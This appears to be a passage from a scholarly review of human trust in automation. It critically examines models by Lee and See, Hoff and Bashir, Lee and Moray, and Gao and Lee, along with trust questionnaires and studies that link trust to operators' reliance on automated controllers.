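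Parts of the theory are definite enough to be tested, though, and a prediction based on complacency has failed. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire meant to measure people's general tendency towards complacency. When the automation's reliability was constant, high scorers detected 53.4 per cent of its failures and low scorers only 18.7 per cent, the reverse of what the label implies. Lee and See suggested that trusting people might be better at adjusting their trust to the machine. They may be right, and they did ask for further research, but until someone tests the suggestion separately, the theory is compatible with high scorers missing either more failures or fewer, which is more favourable to Dekker and Hollnagel.

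Lee and See themselves address the danger of overgeneralisation. They warn that machines have no intentions, and they expect trust to matter mainly where complexity and uncertainty prevent people from evaluating every option. Even so, their account of feelings extrapolates a long way from gambling to control rooms.

The feedback argument may not need trust at all. If we replace Clara's and David's trust with the success rate each of them expects from the pump, the same split appears. The rumour about false alarms doesn't show that trust is needed either, because it could have changed what people expected without changing how they felt. In Lee and See's chain, trust differs from such beliefs because it is an affective evaluation of them. The concept therefore depends most on the part of the model with the least direct evidence. Researchers could test that part by changing how people feel about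 a machine while holding constant how often they expect it to work, and then measuring whether reliance changes.

### Trust as a two-way relation

In the 2004 model, trust is one-way, from the person to the machine. Lee and See noted that people who trust each other are each aware of the other's behaviour, intentions and trust, but that a person and a machine lack this mutual awareness. They cited an experiment by Lewandowsky and colleagues in which operators of a pasteurisation plant could hand control of the pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. People were more likely to delegate to the supposed colleague if they thought that others saw them as untrustworthy, but this belief did not affect whether they delegated to the automation.

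Chiou and Lee (2021), in *Trusting Automation*, argue that more capable automation and flatter organisational hierarchies call for a different framing of trust. They describe trust as a relation that develops between a person and a machine, and whose course depends on the decision situation, the signs the two exchange, the sequence of their interactions and their strategies. They argue that designers should make automation responsive to support a continuing process of trusting, rather than maximise trust or merely calibrate it. Success then includes outcomes of the whole system, such as cooperation and resilience.

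This fits machines that adapt to their users better than the 2004 model does. For example, an automated car might hand over control earlier to a driver who reacts slowly. How well the car serves her then depends partly on her behavior, which depends partly on her trust.

It also makes trust harder to measure than in the pasteurisation plant, where the experimenter controlled the pump's trustworthiness. Two drivers whose adaptive cars start with the same software soon have cars that behave differently, so a difference in their trust may reflect the drivers, the cars or the history between them. Trust can no longer be compared with a fixed level of capability, because a change in trust can change the car's capability. Cooperation and resilience are even harder to measure, since resilience shows only when something unexpected goes wrong, which may happen once or not at all in a short experiment.

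An experimenter could recover some control by pairing drivers. One member of each pair would drive a simulated car that adapts to her. The other's car would replay the same handovers at the same moments, regardless of what he did. Any difference in trust between the two groups would come from the car's responsiveness rather than from the number or timing of the handovers. The design would test whether responsiveness affects trust as Chiou and Lee suppose, though it would not measure a relationship as such.

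## Hoff and Bashir's three layers and the questionnaires that measure trust

Lee and See's model explains how trust leads to reliance. Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed research on why trust varies so much between people, tasks and machines. They searched for experiments from January 2002 to June 2013 in which people used an automated system to achieve a goal, and kept those that related trust, or a behaviour linked to trust, to some other variable. This left 127 studies in 101 papers. They sorted the causes of trust in these studies into three layers.

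### A classification of causes

Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation in general, which may vary with culture, age, gender and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as risk, workload and the person's mood. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the particular machine, from its reputation before using it and from experience afterwards.

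Suppose an operator who is wary of machines takes over an automatic pump on a busy night shift, after a colleague has praised the pump. Her wariness is dispositional, the busy shift is situational, and the praise contributes to learned trust. The model implies that all three affect her trust, but it doesn't specify whether the praise outweighs the wariness, or whether a busy shift affects wary people more than trusting ones.

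There may be no general weights for the attributes of trust. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, argues that the importance of any attribute depends entirely on context. Statistical reliability is critical for the mechanism that shuts down a nuclear reactor, and almost nothing else matters. Appearance can matter more for an espresso machine, which a buyer may return for being ugly even if it works perfectly.

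Almost any cause of trust concerns the person, the circumstances or the machine, so a newly discovered cause would hardly ever count against the three layers. The model's claims about time are easier to test. According to the model, dispositions should matter most before people know a machine and less as they gain experience. This part of the model would be wrong if general faith in technology predicted trust as well after a year of use as on the first day. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023), a meta-analysis of trust questionnaires, cites studies in which the effect of that faith weakened with use.

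### Measuring a layer

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a guide to the available methods, criticises Hoff and Bashir, as well as Lee and See, for not linking their models to particular measures. Without such links, a researcher who doesn't find a predicted effect can't tell whether the theory or the questionnaire was at fault.

Researchers disagree about which layer propensity questionnaires measure. Before people use a particular machine, these questionnaires ask how much they tend to trust technology. Razin and Feigh class this tendency as dispositional. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) gave such a questionnaire to US Army aviators in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*. They cited the same model by Hoff and Bashir but described the questionnaire as measuring initial learned trust.

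Razin and Feigh also arrive at three layers and take this as support for Hoff and Bashir, but the two models agree more on the names of the layers than on their contents. Razin and Feigh's situational layer consists of familiarity with the product, its resemblance to other systems and the user's emotional response to it. Hoff and Bashir would count reputation and past experience as sources of learned trust. Risk and workload, which are central to Hoff and Bashir's situational layer, are external factors in Razin and Feigh's model.

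The questions may also work differently before and after use. In *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale*, Cui, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) wrote questions about Lee and See's performance, process and purpose. Answers about trust after use fell into three groups that reflected the model, but answers about trust before use fell into only two. If experience changes the structure of trust, subtracting an early score from a later one does not measure growth in a single quantity. However, Cui and colleagues asked about early trust in products not yet on the market, such as highly automated cars, and later trust in familiar ones, such as phone navigation. The choice of products could therefore explain the different groupings as well as experience could.

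### What the questionnaires ask

Razin and Feigh found 62 different questionnaires in 173 experimental papers published up to June 2021. About a third of the papers used a questionnaire the researchers had developed themselves, and one in eight used a single question. The most influential questionnaires include those by Muir, Jian and colleagues, Madsen and Gregor, McKnight and colleagues, and Körber. The table gives Razin and Feigh's main reservation about each except McKnight's, which they rate the strongest and most complete.

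| Questionnaire | Questions | Topics | Reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muir | 9 | Competence, responsibility, predictability, dependability, faith | Few tests of validity |
| Jian and colleagues | 12 | Confidence, reliability, integrity, suspicion, deception | Groups of words taken from trust between people |
| Madsen and Gregor | 25 | Understandability, competence, reliability, faith, attachment | The five proposed factors did not emerge from the answers |
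| McKnight and colleagues | 39 | Functions, reliability, helpfulness, faith in technology, intended use | Takes longer to complete |
| Körber | 17 | Reliability, understandability, developers' intentions, familiarity, propensity | Nothing on whether the system keeps to rules and norms |

Jian's questionnaire is the most popular, and more than a fifth of the papers used it. Seven of its statements are favourable, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system has integrity". Five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system".

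Jian and colleagues built their trust questionnaire from words that people associate with trust. They grouped the words by meaning, using similarity judgements from 30 students. They did this separately for trust in general, trust between people and trust in machines, then based the questionnaire on the groups for trust between people. In the groups for machines, "integrity" was no longer placed with "honour", which suggests to Razin and Feigh that it meant soundness rather than virtue. The procedure also favoured emotionally strong words and dropped neutral ones like "competence" and "predictability". The field's standard measure therefore includes an item on whether a machine is underhanded but none on whether it is competent, although "reliable" and "dependable" partly overlap with competence.

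### Consistent answers and what they mean

About a quarter of the 62 questionnaires had no reported check of reliability or validity. For another quarter, the only reported check was Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the questions. For k questions with equally spread answers and an average correlation of r between them, it is:

alpha = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

A longer questionnaire gets a higher alpha even if its questions are no better. Three questions with an average correlation of 0.4 give an alpha of 0.67, and twelve questions with the same average correlation give 0.89.

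Cronbach's alpha for Jian's questionnaire is generally above 0.85, but this doesn't show that the questionnaire measures one thing. Its seven favourable statements could correlate with each other at 0.6, as could its five unfavourable ones, while statements from different sets correlated at only 0.1 after the unfavourable scores were reversed. Alpha would still be 0.86, but the total score would combine two nearly unrelated quantities.

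Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues found something like this split when they tested the questionnaire in an online experiment with 1,485 people, who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The answers pointed to two factors, trust and distrust, rather than one. Scharowski and colleagues argue that these are distinct attitudes and that researchers should measure both. Razin and Feigh are more doubtful, because answers to unfavourably worded questions often group together whatever the questions are about. Adding the statement "The system is honest" would help to show whether wording explains the split. If answers to it group with those for "reliable" rather than those for "deceptive", its opposite in meaning, wording is probably responsible for much of the split.

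Razin and Feigh are more optimistic about the overlap between questionnaires. They grouped the factors from 25 of the better-tested questionnaires under ten headings. Nineteen of the 25 measured whether the machine is capable, fifteen whether it supports the user's goals, and nine whether it keeps to expected norms. They see a consensus emerging behind the different terms. But some of that consensus depends on how they sorted the terms. For example, they put ease of use, process transparency and responsiveness under "shared mental model", and a designer would probably regard those as three different problems.

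Razin and Feigh then pooled the reported links between the factors, which provides some of the weights missing from Hoff and Bashir's model. After allowing for other factors, general trust in the machine had a partial correlation of 0.47 with perceived capability and 0.30 with faith in technology, but individual studies varied widely around both averages. The support for what their abstract calls a "convergent experimentally validated model" is thin, because 15 of the 29 links they examined came from a single source and only 9 from three or more.

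### What behaviour and bodily signals add

A trust rating records only what people are able and willing to report when asked. It misses changes in trust between questions, and the question itself can change the answer. Razin and Feigh warn that asking about deception can make people suspicious of a machine they had not suspected before.

Logs of behaviour avoid this problem but don't record why operators act as they do. Ranes and colleagues distinguish delegation, in which the operator switches the automation on unprompted, from compliance, in which she does so after a prompt. The log entry is the same whether an aviator complies because he trusts the automation or because he is overwhelmed. The log also doesn't show whether an operator who leaves the automation on is ignoring it or watching it closely.

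Eye tracking can also help measure trust. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, a NASA analysis of three experiments, found that people with more trust in the automation's performance looked at it less. Trust in its process or purpose was not linked to attention in this way. A questionnaire that combines all three into one score could hide this difference. Gaze is also ambiguous, since people look away from a machine they distrust when something else is more urgent.

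Heart rate and skin conductance can be recorded continuously without interrupting the operator, but they mainly reflect arousal. An operator's pulse may rise because she distrusts the autopilot or because she is flying through a storm. Ranes and colleagues left such signals out of their trust measures because they consider them closer to stress. Zhang and colleagues, who study automated vehicles, recommend combining questionnaires, behaviour and bodily signals. Combining them helps when the measures have different weaknesses. But a storm can raise an operator's pulse, workload and use of the autopilot at the same time, and agreement between those measures would then not be evidence about trust.

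### Do trust scores predict reliance?

Razin and Feigh's analysis found a partial correlation of 0.63 between general trust and the intention to use a machine, after a correction for publication bias that raised it from 0.55. This does not establish that trust questionnaires predict actual use, because intentions are also questionnaire answers. Someone who tends to tick high numbers will report both more trust and a stronger intention, and may still leave the machine off.

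The link with actual behaviour is much weaker. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the correlations between people's trust in automation and their dependence on it, and found them "quite low" on average. Jieun Lee's replications of the pasteurisation experiment also found weak correlations.

Trust and use can be closely linked within each person even if the correlation between them across people is low. Suppose that Eva rates her trust at 40 and uses the automation 70 per cent of the time, while Farid rates his at 80 and uses it 30 per cent of the time. After an upgrade, both ratings and both percentages rise by 15 points, so each person's trust and use have risen together. But a supervisor who used the questionnaire to find people likely to rely too much on the automation would watch Farid, even though Eva hands over most of her work.

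Ranes and colleagues used a flight simulation to test whether scores on trust questionnaires predict how people use automation. Seventeen aviators each completed four trials of about five minutes, handling four tasks at once with optional automation for each. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in two trials and 90 per cent reliable in the other two. The aviators filled in a propensity questionnaire at the start and Jian's questionnaire after every trial. Neither score predicted how long they left the automation on, how often they delegated or how often they complied with prompts. The automation's reliability did not significantly affect its use either.

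How often aviators delegated did depend on the task. Out of 68 opportunities for each task (17 aviators in four trials), they delegated resource management 59 times and target tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24. They complied with prompts more often when their workload was high. Each additional 10 per cent of time spent using the automation added about one point to the task score.

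These results count against using a general trust score to predict what an aviator will do, but they don't show that trust is irrelevant. With 17 people, even an observed correlation of zero between individuals' trust and use would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.48 to 0.48. The aviators also filled in Jian's questionnaire after the behaviour it was supposed to predict. One score per trial cannot explain why the same aviator delegated tracking but kept communications. Explaining that would require a separate question about each task.

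Ranes and colleagues also did not measure self-confidence, which may be the missing factor. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, distinguishes automation that is always present from automation that people choose to switch on. A small body of research on the second kind links people's choice to use it with their trust and self-confidence together, rather than with the automation's accuracy.

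### Does changing trust change reliance?

Even a high correlation would not show that trust causes reliance. The usual experiment changes the machine's reliability and measures the effects. Patton and Wickens found that higher reliability raised both trust and dependence, and that trust ratings rose twice as fast. Since the two have no common unit, the ratio matters less than the fact that both increased. But reliability also affects how much work the machine saves and how often the operator has to step in.

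Researchers often use mediation analysis to try to isolate trust's role. They estimate how much reliability raises trust, then how much reliance rises with trust among people whose machines were equally reliable, and multiply the two. The product is supposed to be the part of reliability's effect on reliance that passes through trust.

An invented case shows how this can go wrong. Suppose trust has no effect on reliance. Operators form an expectation of how often the pump will succeed. Their trust rating and the percentage of time they leave the pump in automatic mode each depend only on this expectation and separate random noise. A more reliable pump raises the expectation by 10 points. Among operators with the same pump, the expectations and the noise in the ratings each have a standard deviation of 10 points.

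In the experiment, higher reliability will then raise both trust and automatic time by 10 points. Among operators with the same pump, each extra point of trust is associated with an extra half point of automatic time, because half the variation in ratings is noise. The mediation analysis multiplies 10 by 0.5 and attributes 5 of the 10 points to trust, although the correct figure is zero. A better questionnaire, with noise half as large, would increase the error, because the analysis would then attribute 8 points to trust.

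The error arises because the experimenter randomly assigned the pumps but not the participants' levels of trust. Random assignment supports the claims that reliability affects trust and that reliability affects reliance. It doesn't support the claim that trust affects reliance, because anything that influences both trust and reliance can produce the same pattern. Repeating the experiment with more people would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. Structural equation models, which fit a whole diagram of such links at once, have the same limitation. Razin and Feigh stress that these models do not prove causality and that a good fit shows at most that a causal account is plausible.

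Merritt (2011) used video clips to put people in a good or bad mood before they screened X-ray images with the same automated aid. Happier people liked and trusted the aid more. Early in the task, only liking predicted reliance, but trust began to predict it later. This is some support for Lee and See's view that feelings matter, but a good mood could also make people less careful, which would increase reliance regardless of trust.

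Any single manipulation is likely to change more than trust, so a more convincing test would use several that have little in common, such as a rumour about the machine, a friendlier voice and an apology after a fault. If equal changes in trust produced roughly equal changes in reliance each time, an explanation that left out trust would need a different hidden cause for each manipulation. If the rumour changed reliance but the voice changed only trust ratings, expectations would probably explain the change in reliance.

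### Trust in generative AI

Sheridan predicted in 2019, without data, that trust in automation would come to resemble trust in people as machines became more intelligent, and he proposed judging machines by moral attributes such as care, fairness and loyalty. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) surveyed users of generative AI in China and the United States. They drew their questions from interviews and from existing scales of trust in technology and in people.

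Sun and colleagues ran an exploratory factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people answer alike, on 1,546 responses. They then checked the grouping with a confirmatory analysis of 1,426 responses from another wave of the survey. Few of the older questionnaires had their structure tested on held-out data. The four factors were affective trust, competence trust, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. Sun and colleagues also sorted users into six profiles based on each user's combination of these factors.

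The separate factor for affective trust suggests that a questionnaire about accuracy and reliability alone would miss part of how people regard a chatbot. A user might feel close to it without thinking it knows much. The factor for perceived risk is harder to interpret. In Lee and See's model, risk influences the decision to rely on a machine but is not part of trust. Someone who asks a chatbot about a dangerous drug interaction may see high risk and still trust the answer. If a high risk score automatically lowers her trust score, the questionnaire can't record that combination.

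The large samples make the four factors more credible as a description of how people answer the questions, but they don't show what people with different profiles do when a chatbot is wrong. A study of that would need to measure users' trust first, then give them a mixture of correct and incorrect chatbot answers and record which ones they check. Users with high affective trust and low competence trust would be the most informative group, because the two scores predict opposite behaviour.

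## Lee and Moray's time-series model of plant operators

John Lee and Neville Moray asked people running the simulated pasteurisation plant to rate their trust after every trial. This let them see how quickly trust fell after a fault and how long it took to recover, which they couldn't have learned from a single rating at the end of the experiment. Their results, published in 1992 and 1994, included one equation for trust and another for the use of automation.

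### Two faults in sixty trials

Yang, Schemanske and Searle describe the 1992 experiment in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021). Participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. A transient pump fault began on trial 26 and a continuous one on trial 40, so Lee and Moray could compare a pump that recovered at once with one that did not. Ratings rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

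A faulty pump kept running but missed its set rate. *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998), a US Air Force report that adapts the work to pilots, gives the average errors as 15, 20, 30 and 35 per cent, with random variation around each. Lee and Moray coded these as 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the analysis, so the step from 15 to 20 per cent counts as much as the step from 20 to 30.

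Lee and Moray began with an ordinary regression, which related trust to the current fault and to the plant's performance, measured as output divided by input. This regression did not account for earlier trials. If the pump failed on trial 26 and worked perfectly on trial 27, the regression would predict the same trust on trial 27 as if the pump had never failed. They therefore used a time-series model, which predicts a quantity partly from its own earlier values.

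### The trust equation

With the coefficients that Raeth and Reising report, and a term for random noise, the equation is:

trust = 0.570 × previous trust − 0.740 × fault + 0.296 × previous fault + 0.062 × performance − 0.013 × previous performance + noise

"Previous" means one trial earlier. Fault is the code from 1 to 4, or 0 if the pump works, and performance ranges from 0 to 100. The noise term covers everything else that affects a rating.

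The first term produces the inertia. Suppose the carry-over were 0.5 and the equation had no separate term for the previous fault. A fault that lowered trust by 2 points would then leave a deficit of 1 point on the next trial, then 0.5 and 0.25 on the two after that. The invented 30 per cent rule has the same form, with a carry-over of 0.7.

The full equation behaves differently because of the previous-fault term. The previous rating already includes the drop in trust caused by the previous fault, so the term's positive sign does not mean that a recent fault makes people more trusting. The carry-over passes on 57 per cent of that drop to the next trial, and the previous-fault term offsets 40 per cent of the original drop, which leaves 17 per cent. The same arithmetic leaves 36 per cent of the effect of a bad output figure.

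The table shows how far trust falls below its fault-free level when the largest fault occurs. The 20-point loss of performance is invented.

| Event | Same trial | 1 trial later | 2 trials later | 3 trials later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault for one trial, output unharmed | 2.96 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Performance down 20 points for one trial | 1.24 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Both together | 4.20 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
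| Fault continues, output unharmed | 2.96 | 3.46 | 3.75 | 3.91 |

Trust lags both when it falls and when it recovers. A continuing fault keeps lowering it, towards a total loss of about 4.1 points, and a transient fault leaves it slightly lower for several trials. But most of the change is immediate. The carry-over of 0.570 is a better guide to how long unexplained fluctuations last than to how long a fault's effect lasts. The figure of 17 per cent is also uncertain, since it is the difference between two estimates, each with its own error.

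Gao and Lee cite 0.5 as the value that reflected inertia in this experiment, and they use it in their own model. A model that keeps the carry-over without the correcting terms will predict a slower recovery from faults than Lee and Moray's equation does.

### One trial back

Lee and Moray included only one previous trial in their model because, as Moray told Raeth and Reising, terms for two or three trials back did not improve the fit. He also said that people in this experiment did not use more than "one back". An equation with one lag can still have a long memory, because the previous rating contains a residue of the rating before it, and so on back to the first trial.

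The model's coefficients depend on the length of a trial, which was six minutes. Raeth and Reising applied the same coefficients to a simulated combat mission in steps of 12 seconds. With a carry-over of 0.570 per step, half of a disturbance disappears in about 15 seconds, compared with about seven minutes in the plant. Matching the plant's rate of decay would require a carry-over of about 0.98 per step. Raeth and Reising partly offset the problem by averaging over a longer stretch of the past, and they acknowledge that matching the original interval would have been more accurate.

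A value of 0.98 might not be right either. The carry-over should depend on elapsed time if operators regain trust in a pump because time passes, but on the number of good trials, however short, if they regain it because they see the pump work again. Every trial in the plant had the same length, so both explanations fit the data equally well.

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the equation requires measures of faults and performance as inputs, which restricts it to tasks like the original one. The equation also sets no upper limit on trust. With performance steady at 90 and no faults, Raeth and Reising's printed version settles at about 10.3 on a scale that ends at 10.

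### Why trust lags

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also object that the model neither explains nor tests why trust should be a linear combination of past trust, performance and faults. The coefficient of 0.570 describes a tendency for high ratings to follow high ratings, which quite different processes could produce. An operator may treat one bad trial as weak evidence and wait for more before changing her mind. She may be annoyed with the pump and need time to calm down. Or she may remember that she gave it a 7 last time and adjust from there. Boredom or growing skill, which the equation omits, could also push her ratings in the same direction for several trials.

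Averaging can even create a lag that no operator has. Suppose eight operators each lose 2 points of trust after a fault. Four return to full trust on the next trial, two more on the trial after that and one more on the trial after that. The average deficit is then 1 point, 0.5 and 0.25, as in the example with a carry-over of 0.5, yet each operator who recovered did so in a single jump. Researchers need individual operators' ratings to rule this out, because the average can be the same whether operators recover gradually or all at once.

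Some of these explanations lead to different predictions. Experimenters could ask one group for a rating after every trial and another group only after every third. If people adjust from their last rating, the carry-over from one rating to the next should be about 0.57 in both groups. If trust instead carries over from trial to trial, whether or not it is rated, the figure should drop to about 0.19 (0.57³) in the second group. Experimenters could also tell some operators, truthfully, that an engineer has replaced the faulty part. Operators who lost trust because they were weighing evidence should then regain most of it at once, while those who lost it out of annoyance might stay annoyed.

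How a designer should respond to the lag depends on which explanation is correct. A repair notice would address operators' caution but do little about their annoyance, and no remedy is needed if the lag comes from how people fill in rating scales.

### Trust minus self-confidence

The trust equation predicts a rating, not whether an operator uses the controller. In the second experiment of Lee's 1992 dissertation, operators rated their self-confidence as well as their trust. The model of their behaviour, in the form that Raeth and Reising give, is:

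use = φ × previous use + A × (trust − self-confidence) + B × individual bias + noise

Use is the percentage of a trial that the operator spends in automatic mode. φ (phi) represents how much use carries over from one trial to the next, so behaviour has an inertia separate from that of trust. Individual bias is an operator's general leaning towards automatic or manual control.

Suppose Grace rates her trust in the pump controller at 8 and her self-confidence at 9, while Hugo rates his trust at 4 and his self-confidence at 2. If the two have the same bias and the same history, the equation predicts that Hugo will use the automation more, even though Grace trusts it more, because only Hugo's trust exceeds his self-confidence.

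Using only the difference between the two ratings is a strong assumption. The model makes the same prediction for Grace as for someone who rates the controller at 2 and herself at 3, although a person with so little faith in either might behave quite differently. Raeth and Reising observe that a single weight forces trust and self-confidence to balance each other, and they suggest giving each its own. A later master's thesis, *Cognitive Modeling for Human-Automation Interaction*, models the two as coupled states and uses data from 340 participants to estimate how each combination affects the decision to rely on the machine.

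An operator's own ability may also affect her trust directly. Yang and colleagues had 75 people pick out pictures they had seen before, first alone and then with advice from an automated aid, and rate their trust after each of 40 trials. Correct advice raised trust more when the person had first chosen the wrong picture. Wrong advice lowered trust more when the final answer was wrong too. Lee and Moray's trust equation can accommodate the second finding, because its performance term reflects bad outcomes, but it has no term for whether the person's initial choice was right.

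A linear equation also doesn't suit the way operators switch between manual and automatic control. With invented values of 0.6 for φ, 4 for A and 20 points for the contribution of bias, an operator whose trust exceeds her self-confidence by 3 points settles at 80 per cent automatic control. If a fault reverses the gap to −3, the equation gives 56 per cent on the next trial, then 42, then 33. But Gao and Lee report that operators seldom engaged the automation for only part of a trial. An S-shaped curve, which moves quickly from nearly all manual to nearly all automatic, described the earlier data better. The linear model may still accurately describe the average of a group in which some operators have switched and others haven't.

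### Sixty to eighty-seven per cent

Lee reports that the model accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the three automatic controllers. This is the percentage by which the sum of the model's squared prediction errors is smaller than the sum from predicting the average every time.

Lee describes a third experiment, which used different faults, as a replication in which the model again fit operators' use of the automation. This is good evidence that the form of the equation was not specific to one pattern of faults. It is weaker evidence that the model can predict behavior, since the same equation can fit two sets of data with different coefficients. The strength of the link between trust and task allocation may also depend on who or what takes over the task. *The dynamics of trust*, which reports two later process-control experiments, found that the link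 had the same form for human partners as for automation but was weaker for human partners.

The third experiment also gave some independent support for the bias term. In the second experiment, bias was any constant leaning the analysis found in an operator's behaviour, so it described that behaviour without explaining it. In the third, operators' biases corresponded to their general attitudes towards automation. A designer might therefore estimate a new operator's bias by asking about her attitudes before she starts.

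The percentages are hard to interpret because they measure the variance explained by past use, bias and the trust gap together. Past use alone could account for most of that variance. For example, an operator might start in automatic mode, stay in it for 10 trials, run the next 20 by hand and return to automatic for the last 10. A rule that predicts she will repeat her last choice is wrong on only two of the 40 trials, when she switches. With use at either 0 or 100 per cent, the rule accounts for 80 per cent of the variance, yet it makes no reference to trust and misses both of the decisions that a model of trust is supposed to explain. The figure would be 90 per cent with one switch and 60 per cent with four, which is roughly the range that Lee reports.

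Lee's summary of the experiments gives no figure for this rule, or for past use and bias without the ratings. Gao and Lee offer a partial substitute from the later orange juice data. When reliance in their own model depended only on past reliance and random variation, the model accounted for 38 per cent of the variance in one condition, compared with 79 per cent for the full version. That suggests that something besides habit affected reliance. But the random variation soon left the simulated operators equally likely to choose either mode, so the last-time rule might have done much better than 38 per cent.

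Suppose that past use alone explained 75 per cent of the variance in Lee and Moray's data, that adding bias raised this to 78 per cent, and that adding trust minus self-confidence raised it to 82 per cent. The trust and self-confidence ratings would then explain 4 of the remaining 22 percentage points. This modest gain in prediction would not show that trust hardly matters, because an operator's use of automation on the last trial may itself have depended on her trust at the time, and the analysis would count that influence as an effect of past use.

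The timing of the ratings may also be a problem, as it was with the Army aviators' questionnaires. The equation pairs each trial's use of the automation with ratings from the same trial, which operators may have given at its end, as they did in the 1992 experiment. An operator who has just spent six minutes running the pump by hand may report low trust partly to make sense of what she did. A fair forecast would use the ratings from the previous trial.

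The trials on which operators switch modes are the best place to look for an effect of trust. A held-out test could involve predicting when new operators will switch under a different pattern of faults. The last-time rule would miss every switch because it always predicts that operators will repeat their previous choice. If the gap between trust and self-confidence narrowed or reversed before switches, and did so much less often when operators stayed in the same mode, the ratings would provide information that past behaviour does not.

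## Gao and Lee's model of switching between automatic and manual control

Operators of the orange juice plant tended to stay in one mode for a whole trial, a pattern that Lee and Moray's linear equation does not capture well. Gao and Lee modelled the switch between modes with an equation for each link in Lee and See's diagram, from information to reliance.

### Where the threshold comes from

The switching mechanism comes from decision field theory, which Busemeyer and Townsend published in 1993. In this theory, a person choosing between two options shifts her attention between the possible outcomes. Each thought nudges her preference towards one option, and she chooses when the preference passes a threshold. A high threshold makes her slower but less likely to act on a stray thought.

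Gao and Lee illustrate the theory with invented payoffs. In automatic mode, an operator loses 500 points if the automation fails and gains 500 if a fault affects manual control instead. Under manual control, she gains 200 if the automation fails and loses 200 if the fault affects manual control. If she gives 60 per cent of her attention to the possibility that the automation fails, automatic mode is worth 0.6 × (−500) + 0.4 × 500 = −100, and manual control is worth 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × (−200) = 40. On average, each moment of thought then moves her preference 140 points towards manual control.

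The original theory covers a single decision, but a plant operator makes many, and each one affects what she sees next. Gao and Lee therefore added beliefs that carry over from one decision to the next. They also changed how preference grows. With a steady advantage of 0.3 for one option and a growth rate of 0.5, preference settles at 0.6 in the original version but at 0.3, the size of the advantage, in theirs.

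That change makes the model's predictions about operators optimistic. In the model, anyone who can see both modes at work becomes well calibrated given enough time, apart from random variation. Lee and See thought that people monitor automation less when they trust it, which could sustain overtrust for years, but Gao and Lee's equations don't include any effect of trust on monitoring.

### The equations

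The first equation describes the operator's belief about the automation's capability, on a scale from 0 to 1. While she can see how the automation performs, it is:

new belief = old belief + (1/b1) × (capability − old belief)

While she cannot, her belief drifts back to where it started:

new belief = old belief + (1/b0) × (initial belief − old belief)

Trust follows belief with a lag:

new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × new belief + random variation

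Two more equations of the same form describe her belief about her own manual skill and her self-confidence. The last equation compares the two attitudes:

preference = trust − self-confidence

The operator switches to manual control when her preference for automatic control falls below −θ and to automatic control when it rises above θ. Between these thresholds, she stays in her current mode.

Gao and Lee fitted the model to data from an experiment in which some operators heard sounds that reflected the state of the plant and others heard meaningless noise. The table gives the values for operators who heard the informative sounds.

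| Parameter | What it represents | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b1 | How poorly the display conveys capability (1 is perfect) | 2 |
| b0 | How slowly belief returns to its starting point when there is nothing to see | 50 |
| s | How quickly trust follows belief (1 is at once) | 0.5 |
| θ | The gap between trust and self-confidence needed for a switch | 0.27 |
| σ² | The size of the random variation | 0.1 |
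| z | The initial gap between trust and self-confidence | 0.3 |

For operators who heard meaningless noise, Gao and Lee raised b1 to 10 and σ² to 0.2. They count five free parameters rather than six because they calculate θ from σ².

Almost every term in Gao and Lee's model specifies something that Lee and See left open. Of the three kinds of information in Lee and See's diagram, only performance enters the equations. Process and purpose can matter only by changing an operator's initial belief or how well she reads the display. Lee and See describe trust as ultimately a feeling, but the model defines it as a delayed copy of a belief. The model gives trust and self-confidence equal weight and assumes that both can be measured on the same scale as capability, although they have no common unit. Researchers still use the comparison between trust and self-confidence. *Belief Updating and Delegation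 in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) treats it as the classic account of delegation and tests whether earlier beliefs and self-confidence together predict when people delegate to AI.

Gao and Lee's model barely accounts for risk. Decision field theory accounts for it through payoffs, but Gao and Lee replaced the payoffs with the difference between the two capabilities. Their equations therefore give the same preference for a juice plant and a nuclear reactor with equally reliable controllers. The stakes can affect switching only through θ, since a careful operator may want a larger gap before she switches. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues write that the model takes account of risk through its payoffs, without a separate variable, but that describes decision field theory rather than Gao and Lee's version.

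The value of s comes from Lee and Moray's experiment, so it has the same timescale problem as Raeth and Reising's combat simulation. Lee and Moray treated a whole trial as one step, but Gao and Lee's steps must be shorter, because without a threshold their simulated operators switch modes repeatedly within a trial.

### One fault and one repair

The model is easiest to follow without the random variation. Suppose an operator starts in automatic mode with belief and trust both at 1, her self-confidence stays at 0.7, and the other values are those in the table. The automation's capability then drops to 0.2.

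| Step | Belief | Trust | Trust − self-confidence | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | Automatic |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.10 | Automatic |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.10 | Automatic |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.25 | Automatic |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.35 | Switches to manual |

By step 2 she trusts herself more than the automation, but she keeps using it until the gap exceeds the threshold of 0.27. The model therefore has three sources of delay: belief lags behind capability, trust lags behind belief, and the threshold delays the switch to manual control.

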